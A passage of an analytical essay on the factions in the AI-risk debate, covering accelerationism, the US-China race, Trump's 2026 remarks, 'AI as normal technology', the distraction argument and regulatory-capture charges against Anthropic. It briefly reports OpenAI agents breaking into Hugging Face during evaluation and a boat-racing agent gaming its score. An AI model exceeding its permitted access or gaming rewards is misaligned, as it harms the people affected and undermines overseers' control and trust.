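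His better answer is that delays tend to last. He blames the halt of nuclear power on the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that a technology should not be used until someone shows it is safe. President Nixon wanted 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, and the country never built them. At 6 million lives a year, a fifty-year delay would mean 300 million lives lost, and it would have to lower the risk of extinction by 3.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. The growth argument is therefore strong against an open-ended ban, but not against a short pause unless the pause is likely to become a ban.

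### The race with China

Andreessen's June essay ended with a danger he did take seriously, that China would dominate AI. "We win, they lose," he wrote, in a line that Fortune (2023) quoted. The argument has become the most influential of the three:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a lasting economic and military advantage.
2. China's government would use that advantage to control its own people and would export the same methods.
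3. Restrictions would slow the United States but not China.
4. So the United States should build as fast as it can.

Trump has defended the claim that restrictions would bind only one side by saying that China has none, which is false. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), that China already has a fairly complete system of AI regulation, with special rules for humanlike AI and for agents. A state newspaper has an interest in printing that, but the rules are public, and China has regulated public chatbots since 2023. Accelerationists can fairly reply that rules about products needn't limit how powerful the underlying models become. China's regulations also don't show that its government would join a slowdown.

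The idea of winning assumes that the winner can control the AI it builds. If safety advocates are right about loss of control, the first country to build such a system loses along with everyone else. The China argument can't answer that fear, because it assumes the fear is mistaken. The argument is much stronger on misuse, since American restraint wouldn't stop another government from using AI to build weapons.

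Wanting to stay ahead doesn't always mean going faster. A country with a year's lead could spend part of it on safety, or it could slow its rival. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in five other countries (*Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, Bloomberg report in Business Standard, 2026). People who believe in the race have reason to support this kind of government regulation of AI.

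### What Trump said in autumn 2026

The same report quoted Trump telling foreign leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Eleven days earlier he had said on American television that he didn't mind guardrails, and in September he had called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. His fuller record is more consistent than these three statements suggest.

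In Ireland on the weekend of 12 September, a day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". But he also said "We can put guardrails", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He made the "hoax" remark on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. On 24 September, before a summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump said in a statement that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

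The softer language came in an interview with CBS on 8 November, just after the midterm elections. Trump thought the country could manage the dangers and was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards, but he did not want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters (2026) noted in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* that the level of safeguards he would accept remained unclear. Xiao pointed to the timing, since many American voters oppose new data centres and want stricter regulation. In Shenzhen, just before rejecting "robust" regulation, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

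These remarks fit the view that extinction is a fantasy, smaller dangers are manageable, and no rule should make the United States lose its lead. The tone changed more than the policy. The biggest change may concern China. On 20 November, News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety rules* (2026) reported that the two presidents wanted to cooperate, two months after Trump had wanted to leave things alone. This is one small outlet's report of an intention, but if the two governments agreed on rules that bound them both, the main reason Trump gives for avoiding restrictions would no longer apply.

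### Four people who test the label

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions that AI could soon destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific, as reported in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reported that he also questioned the motives of AI leaders who want a slowdown. Huang had a motive of his own, because companies that slow down buy fewer chips. He no longer sells them, since Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November. His motive doesn't make him wrong, but zero is a stronger claim than almost any safety advocate makes, and nobody has the evidence to support it. Huang himself was less certain in August, when he advised laboratories to pace themselves if they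 felt out of control, as Dina (2026) recalled in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doubts the danger on technical grounds. He argues that language models, which learn by predicting text, lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan, so they won't grow into a superintelligence. An OpenAI model's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem makes it harder to believe that such systems can't reason through a long problem, though it is weaker evidence about how well they understand the physical world. LeCun's view is an odd basis for accelerationism, because if language models are a dead end, they are less dangerous but there is also less to gain by racing to build bigger ones.

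Emmett Shear ran OpenAI for about three days in November 2023, between Altman's dismissal and return. He had called himself both a doomer and nearly e/acc. He wanted most technology to move faster but made an exception for AI that might outgrow human control. In September 2023, he had written on Twitter that if AI was moving at a speed of 10, a pause would mean 0, and he would aim for 1 or 2.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned a similar position into a programme. Fortune (2023) presented his essay *My techno-optimism* as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agreed that delaying technology has "very high costs", but thought AI was different enough from other technologies to need special care. He proposed "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. It means speeding up technologies that protect people more than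 they help attackers, such as more secure software and better defences against pandemics. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised the essay for combining ideas "often thought to be in tension".

Andreessen also wants AI for cyberdefence and biological defence, but he would speed up everything else too. Buterin's more selective approach requires someone to decide which technologies are defensive. That can be hard, as with Claude Mythos, which could help both attackers and defenders. Giving selected companies access to Mythos first was close to d/acc in practice.

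A more serious objection is that defences usually come after the harm. Countries took decades to repair the ozone layer after scientists noticed the damage, but a superintelligence might not allow a second attempt. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) gave an answer that no ordinary accelerationist would give. He argued for making AI's users and developers legally liable first. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

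### Is "accelerationist" as loaded as "doomer"?

Many accelerationists chose that name themselves. Andreessen wrote "We believe in accelerationism" and put Beff Jezos at the top of his list of "patron saints", and other investors added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. "Doomer", by contrast, is a name that people usually get from their opponents. It is more comparable to "decel", short for decelerationist, which accelerationists use as an insult for anyone who wants to slow down.

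But most people who use "accelerationist" about AI don't realize that it also refers to white supremacists who commit violence to hasten the collapse of society. Some readers will think of that meaning first, so a reporter who uses the word without explaining it may suggest violent extremism rather than enthusiasm for technology.

The word is also vague. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that when Verdon announced e/acc, the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was "now just a buzzword". It has since come to include people who share little beyond opposition to some AI regulation. Verdon would accept machines as our successors, while Andreessen insists that people will always be the masters of technology. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both e/acc and effective altruism as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the technology industry's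 old impulses. That may be true of some investors, but their motives don't determine whether a pause would cause more deaths than it prevented.

"Accelerationist" is a fair description of people who have adopted the label, but it is about as uninformative as "doomer" when applied to anyone else. "Trump opposes rules that he thinks would help China overtake the United States" is longer than "Trump is an accelerationist", but it lets readers see what he believes and what evidence might change his mind.

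## Positions that fit neither camp

AFP's guide to the AI factions put a "cautious middle" between two opposing camps, implying a single scale from doom to acceleration. That scale mixes how powerful people expect AI to become with how strictly they want governments to control it. Someone who thinks AI is overrated may still want tough laws, while someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may want no new laws at all.

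### Two questions instead of one line

Separating the questions gives a grid with four positions.

| | Wants strict rules | Wants light rules |
|---|---|---|
| Expects AI to far surpass people, perhaps soon | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Bernie Sanders | Marc Andreessen, Guillaume Verdon |
| Expects AI to remain a tool, or doubts that current methods lead to superintelligence | Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell, Emily Bender | Yann LeCun; Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, nearer the middle |

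The two-camp story covers only the top row. Even there, people in the same cell can hold their position for opposite reasons. Andreessen wants light rules because he thinks AI poses no existential danger. *AI regulation is unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that people may misuse AI and that AI may act against human interests, but argues that governments handle both risks badly. The post says that worry about AI and calls for government control "are highly correlated but they should not be."

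The top-left cell includes people with different politics. According to *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), Sanders, a left-wing senator, announced plans in September 2026 for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Some people in the bottom row are worried too. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, but that trying to build one can still do damage.

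The 2023 Munk Debate on AI shows why placing views on a single line from alarmism to accelerationism is misleading. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that it doesn't. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a LessWrong post from that year, described LeCun and Mitchell as both persuasive but their arguments as hard to fit together. LeCun said that AI would bring enormous benefits and that engineers could solve its problems. Mitchell doubted that AI could become an existential threat in the near term, and thought job losses and disinformation mattered more.

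The post's author explained the mismatch by sorting the experts into three groups: "doomers", "boosters" such as LeCun, and "realists" such as Mitchell. On almost any question, two of the groups side against the third. The author expected that LeCun would support a motion calling over-regulation a much bigger threat to humanity than under-regulation, and that Mitchell would oppose it alongside the people she had just debated. Doomers and boosters would unite against the realists on a third motion, that something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at nearly any mental task, is likely within five years.

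That last prediction doesn't fit LeCun, who thinks language models are a dead end. The grid describes him better, placing him in Mitchell's row and Andreessen's column.

One reader of the post also objected that "realist" is as loaded as "doomer" because it takes the side of the group it names. Another noted that the heads of the big AI laboratories fit none of the three groups, because they warn of existential risk while building the technology. According to this reader, Sam Altman and Yudkowsky agree that AI could be extremely dangerous and differ mainly over how hard it is to make safe. The grid doesn't cover that question either, so it has no good place for Altman or for Dario Amodei. It is also better at sorting public positions than people. The post's author later added that Mitchell has acknowledged in an interview that existential risk is possible, but gives it a lower priority.

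### The four narratives

Researchers have proposed a different set of four. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, credit it to Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and three colleagues, whose article "We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI" appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2024. The University of Stuttgart's *New publication* (2024) summarizes the four narratives:

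- Existential risk: future AI could escape human control, perhaps catastrophically.
- Effective accelerationism: rapid development will help solve global problems, and the benefits outweigh the minimal risks.
- Real, immediate societal risks: current threats such as deepfakes and AI's environmental impact matter more than speculation about the distant future.
- Balanced risks: governance should deal with existential and immediate risks together.

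The first three narratives match the top-left, top-right and bottom-left cells of the grid. The balanced narrative doesn't match the remaining cell, because it combines the two kinds of worry with a call for rules against both. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* comes close to the balanced narrative, arguing that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe whether or not extinction is one of them. The name "balanced" is flattering, since it implies that the other three narratives are lopsided.

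The list has no place for someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology that needs few special rules. One reader of the LessWrong post suggested that such people are easy to miss because they see less to fear and less to hope for, so they join the debate less often. The omission matters because dominant narratives can skew policy and research at the expense of less publicized concerns, a warning by Gilardi's team reported in the Hertie School's *Understanding the impact of narratives about generative AI*.

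Anthis and colleagues looked for the disagreements underlying such narratives. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found three recurring debates: how developers create AI, whether an AI system is a passive tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow down or speed up. The debates over mind and speed roughly match the two questions in the grid. The match is not exact because a company can slow down voluntarily, so someone may want slower progress without wanting stricter laws.

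### Present-harm critics and TESCREAL

Present-harm critics usually claim that AI's existing harms are serious and that AI is not powerful enough for fears of extinction to be credible. The second claim has held up poorly. Phillips recounts how Bender, a computational linguist, and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that AI is elaborate autocomplete. Bender had earlier helped popularize the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a program that pieces together word patterns without understanding them. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. However "understanding" is defined, people can no longer judge what such a system can or can't do by calling it autocomplete.

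The claim about existing harms doesn't depend on AI being weak. *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (Grossman, 2026) cites an allegation that the insurer UnitedHealth used a highly inaccurate AI model to deny claims, as well as lawsuits over chatbots that encouraged people to kill themselves. A more accurate model might reduce wrongful denials, but a more persuasive chatbot could do more harm.

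Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres ask a different question: why does anyone want to build AGI? Their answer is a set of overlapping beliefs that they call TESCREAL. DAIR's *TESCREAL* dates the term to 2023 and gives the seven names behind the letters:

- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves;
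- extropianism, an early and especially optimistic form of transhumanism;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machines will soon improve themselves beyond human understanding;
- cosmism, the hope of merging with technology and spreading through space;
- rationalism, here meaning the online community that grew up around LessWrong;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.

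In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They group many doomers and accelerationists together because both expect machines to transform human destiny, though the two disagree about how to get there.

The "TESCREAL" label fits some people well. Verdon expects consciousness to move into machines, and Yudkowsky helped found the rationalist community. It fits Hinton and Bengio less well, since they spent decades in mainstream computer science before they began warning about extinction. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, calls the beliefs "loosely connected" and questions whether the label is informative. Like "doomer", it is mostly a name critics give people. A belief's origins and its holders' motives don't determine whether it is true.

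### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, hold the most detailed position in the bottom row. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should control, and they think picturing it as a separate species is misleading. The word doesn't imply that AI is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) treats whether they are right as the fundamental question about AI.

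Their argument has four main premises:

1. Inventions change society slowly. A better language model is an invention. Someone then has to turn it into a product, such as a legal research tool, and law firms have to adopt that tool, to use an example from the legal journal Jotwell. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades.
2. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so society gets many chances to intervene.
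3. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.
4. Nobody can predict AI's social effects well. Governments should therefore invest in resilience, the ability to adapt to shocks and limit the damage, rather than impose drastic restrictions that would backfire if AI turns out to be normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, support the last premise with a 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of their opponents. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but he conceded to one of them that his predictions about society were mostly wrong. Likewise, many people expected AI to disrupt elections, and by 2025 it had not.

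*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) lists recent AI progress that may count against these positions. Since 2024, the length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every three or four months. In 2026, AI systems solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics and helped a mathematician solve a second, the Riemann hypothesis. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because AI was speeding up the work. In 2022, a group of forecasters with excellent records had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

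None of this refutes the thesis directly, because a proof is an invention and the thesis is about what happens after an invention. Narayanan and Kapoor say the thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself. That makes it hard to test, and they admit that many readers find it almost tautological. But they did make some testable predictions. One was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from May 2026, argued that AI had falsified these predictions or soon would, and results since then favour the reply, more clearly on persuasion than on forecasting. The reply also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to the truth about jobs over the next decade.

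Another prediction, still open, is that AI will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. Kapoor and authors from both sides of the argument made it in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025). In an August 2026 essay that they list in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor reported, based on two case studies, that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. This is compatible with METR's finding, since a tool can speed up researchers without replacing them.

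The premise about deployment looks weaker. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they were being evaluated, and no customer had deployed them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that letting agents reach the internet is a kind of deployment, and that a better-sealed test environment is the sort of outside limit they recommend. If so, deployment begins inside the laboratory, where the public has little say, and society has fewer chances to intervene than they suggested.

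A person can also accept only half of the thesis. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, responds to a critic who agreed that AI's economic effects so far looked normal but thought its cyber and biological risks justified restricting what companies release. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that governments could improve resilience without the power to restrict releases, and had so far been reluctant to try. That reluctance is a problem for their position too, because resilience measures can't protect people unless governments fund them.

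Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to sceptics of this kind, points out that their best arguments concern how fast and how far AI will go, not whether safety advocates are wrong about the direction. Critics at the other end of the bottom row object for different reasons. Watters (2026), for example, rejected the phrase "normal technology" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education.

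### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

If AI is a normal technology, worrying about extinction looks like a waste of time. Many critics think it is worse than that, because it draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Nature made this argument in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes as urging readers to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In outline, it runs:

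1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction uses up some that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. Present harms deserve it more.
4. So people should talk less about extinction.

The argument became prominent again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and several chief executives called for a slowdown. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), in The Intercept, argued that whatever the executives believed or intended, existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But that opposition grew during three years of frequent extinction warnings, so the warnings can't have been a very effective distraction.

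Two articles in the socialist magazine Jacobin fit neither camp. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour accepted that Coxon was sincere but considered extinction a fantasy that obscured real damage. In *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic granted that future superintelligence was worth worrying about, but argued that people were so fixated on it that they were forgetting harms in war and education. Jacobin also printed a reply in which Phillips accused the left of dismissing real dangers as hype.

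Seymour and Marcetic need different premises for the distraction argument. If extinction is a fantasy, any attention it gets is wasted. If it is a real possibility, as Marcetic allows, someone has to compare the harms before deciding which deserves more attention. At a 5 percent chance, extinction may well deserve more. The argument therefore can't show that the risk is small, because its premise about what people deserve to hear already assumes how large the risk is.

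The amount of attention AI gets isn't fixed. A newspaper might run 100 stories about AI in a month, 10 of them about extinction. After a dramatic resignation, it might run 200, 80 of them about extinction. Stories about everything else would fall from 90 percent of the coverage to 60 percent, but their number would rise from 90 to 120. Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that September. That could have been true of the share of coverage even if readers were getting more stories about present harms.

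The best evidence on readers comes from Emma Hoes and Gilardi, the political scientist behind the four narratives. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

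Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read extinction headlines and people who read nothing.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
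| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant at the 5 percent level after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, and with that many, some results will look significant by chance.

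Extinction headlines raised concern about extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, a modest effect. If they distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen, but in five of the six comparisons in the table it rose or barely moved. In the sixth, from Study 2, it fell by 0.42, which narrowly missed significance after correction. Study 3, which was larger, did not repeat that drop. Its figures imply a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as big as the one in Study 2 is unlikely but a small one remains possible. Hoes and Gilardi report "no consistent evidence" of distraction in their results, which is more accurate than their title. In every group of Study 3, people considered AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

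An experiment like this measures what people feel just after reading five headlines and can't show the effect of months of coverage. Participants also rated each concern separately, so they could become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about anything else. An editor choosing a front page, or a legislature with time for one AI bill, has to put some concerns ahead of others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, concluded that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

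The evidence on lawmakers is thinner. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. This is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. But California is only one state, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Swoboda and colleagues also concede some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data might greatly improve fairness without helping to prevent a loss of control.

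Other measures would reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe, because a present harm can itself threaten catastrophe. In spring 2026, according to a CNN report that Marcetic cites, an American military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely reported that the cargo included components for nuclear weapons. Military planes had already taken off to support boarding the ship when officials discovered the mistake. It took only a careless person and an unreliable tool, not a superintelligence, to create this danger, and a war between the two countries could have become nuclear. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that existing AI could make other existential risks worse in this way. Requiring someone to check AI-written intelligence before anyone acts on it would address Marcetic's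 worry about the present and also lower the risk of extinction.

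## The charge that safety advocates spread fear to gain influence

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction often add that somebody profits from it. Several of the people who warn most loudly about AI also sell it, so they may benefit from public fear. A White House official made the best-known version of this charge, against Anthropic, in October 2025.

### The exchange of October 2025

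Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic and heads its policy work, published a speech that month titled *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but when we turn on the light, Clark wrote, we find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

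Clark said he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems pursue goals their makers never intended. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, described an AI agent learning to play a boat-racing game. The agent found it could score more points by circling through the same target, crashing and catching fire each time, so it never finished the race. Clark thought today's language models had the same problem. He was also afraid because AI had begun to write parts of the software that produces its successors.

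Clark proposed mild remedies. He said companies should listen more to the public, and the public should force them to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned behaviour. But he also said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to exploit a crisis.

David Sacks read the speech that way. On 14 October he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

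Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, replied that Anthropic was "one of the good guys". His venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Sacks responded by calling Hoffman a funder of "dirty tricks" against President Trump, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competed with Anthropic, sided with Sacks. Little of this exchange concerned what Anthropic had asked legislators for.

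Amodei addressed that question on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Amodei added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that he would prefer a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

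Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's power. Earlier that year, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, a margin that one company's lobbying can't explain. But he was right that Anthropic was working for state laws. Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company had helped pass them in California, New York and Illinois.

404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* noted that many of the industry's harshest critics would agree with Sacks, but found the charge less convincing from him and Musk, who had their own ways of bending AI policy to suit their investments. Sacks's investments are a good reason to check his claim but not to reject it, and Anthropic's warnings deserve the same treatment.

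Sacks made his accusation while he was the White House's AI and crypto czar, with direct influence over the rules in dispute. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that he left that post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He held the advisory role when he made his statements that autumn, which is why some reporters called him a former official and others a White House adviser.

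### Danger as advertising

People who say that AI companies exploit fear may mean that fear sells the product, or that it persuades governments to pass rules that burden the company's rivals. In Alexander's paraphrase, the first argument is that an AI smart enough to kill all humans must be smart enough for your business workflow. A company can profit from fear that attracts customers and investors even if no law passes, but it profits from regulatory capture only if legislators pass a law that costs its rivals more than it costs the company.

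The advertising theory fits some warnings well. Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous because it was so good at finding software flaws, and companies wanted it for the same reason. When Amodei used the model in his June essay to illustrate AI's power and its risks, he was both warning the public and praising his product.

Warnings about loss of control make much worse advertisements. A bank may want powerful software, but not software that might deceive it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei described the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective" and admitted that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, which he is unlikely to have said to boost sales.

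Critics also point out that warnings tend to arrive with new products, but this timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Clark's speech, for example, came a few weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5, and he called the model "excellent at coding" just before describing signs that it knew it was a tool. Suppose a company launches eight products a year, evenly spaced, and a critic finds any warning within 30 days after a launch suspicious. Those periods cover 240 days, so about two-thirds of the company's warnings would look suspicious even if it chose the dates at random. New evidence of danger also comes from new models, so honest warnings would cluster around launches too. A better test would be whether the company stays quiet when a warning would hurt sales.

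The science writer Philip Ball has a subtler theory, which doesn't require anyone to be lying. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, he argued that Silicon Valley had cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations surpass ordinary understanding, and had done it so well that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". Vanity may well make it easier for people who build AI to believe that it could cause extinction. But Ball also says that the real counter-argument concerns framing and not probabilities. He is wrong about this, because we can't judge how large the danger is from the vanity of AI's makers.

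### The capture argument, step by step

The regulatory capture charge is more serious, because it concerns laws that would bind everyone. Spelled out, it runs:

1. The company would gain from the rules it asks for.
2. It warns of danger in order to get that gain.
3. Its warnings are stronger than its leaders really believe.
4. So the rest of us should discount the warnings.

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals more. If every developer had to pay $5 million a year for safety audits, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it, while one with $50 million would spend 10 percent. The larger company might therefore welcome the rule. AI safety rules could be especially easy to exploit in this way, according to a 2025 article in the journal AI & Society, as summarized by Longterm Wiki. One reason is that regulators have to rely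 on the companies for much of their information.

To show that a company would gain from a proposed rule, a critic needs the rule's text and an estimate of what it would cost each firm. Intention is harder to establish. Internal documents would do it, and so might a pattern, such as a company supporting strict rules that hit its rivals and opposing equally protective rules that hit itself. To show insincerity, a critic needs evidence that the company's leaders say something different in private, or said something different before they had anything to gain. Most people who make the charge offer evidence of gain and assume the intention and insincerity.

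Critics can make a version of this charge without accusing anyone of insincerity. People find it easier to believe what they profit from believing. Investors would also soon stop funding new models at a company whose leaders demanded rules that would ruin it. The AI executives whose companies remain funded could therefore all be sincere and still tend to favour rules their companies can afford.

How large should the discount be? Suppose that you put the chance that some danger is real at 10 percent before a company says anything about it. A fairly reliable company might have a 90 percent chance of warning you about a real danger and a 30 percent chance of warning you about an imaginary one. If it issues a warning, your estimate should rise to

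(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.25,

or 25 percent. A company that profits from fear might be 90 percent likely to issue the warning whether or not the danger is real. Its warning should leave your estimate at 10 percent, exactly where it was.

A motive to spread fear can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the warning evidence that there is no danger.

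### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic account of how sincere and selfish people end up supporting the same law. His 1983 article discussed bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made money from the bans because their legal competitors couldn't sell on Sundays.

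Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in a June 2023 essay. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI needed new restrictions. His bootleggers were executives who stood to profit if regulation protected them from startups and free, open-source models. Andreessen thought that the bootleggers usually win. He also suspected that many apparent Baptists were bootleggers because they were paid to worry about AI, though being paid would not make their concerns wrong. His firm invests in startups, so he had a financial interest in opposing such regulation.

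Yandle's story doesn't show that the Baptists were wrong, because whether a Sunday ban reduces drunkenness depends on how drinkers respond to it, not on who profits from it. One person can also be both a Baptist and a bootlegger, as Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but said it came second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

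The story does, however, suggest looking for a selfish motive in the draft law that a company writes or supports, especially where the safest version and the most profitable version differ. A Baptist would want the police to shut down illegal sellers as well as the legal shops, while a bootlegger would want them to close only the shops.

### Did they believe it before it paid?

Alexander answered the charge in October 2026, calling the corporate-plot stories "clearly false" and giving three reasons. These reasons are good against some versions of the charge but weak against others.

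His first reason is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites Grace's survey, whose respondents were mostly academics, and the warnings of Hinton and Bengio. He also notes that LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Some former insiders also warned at their own expense. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize the company, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

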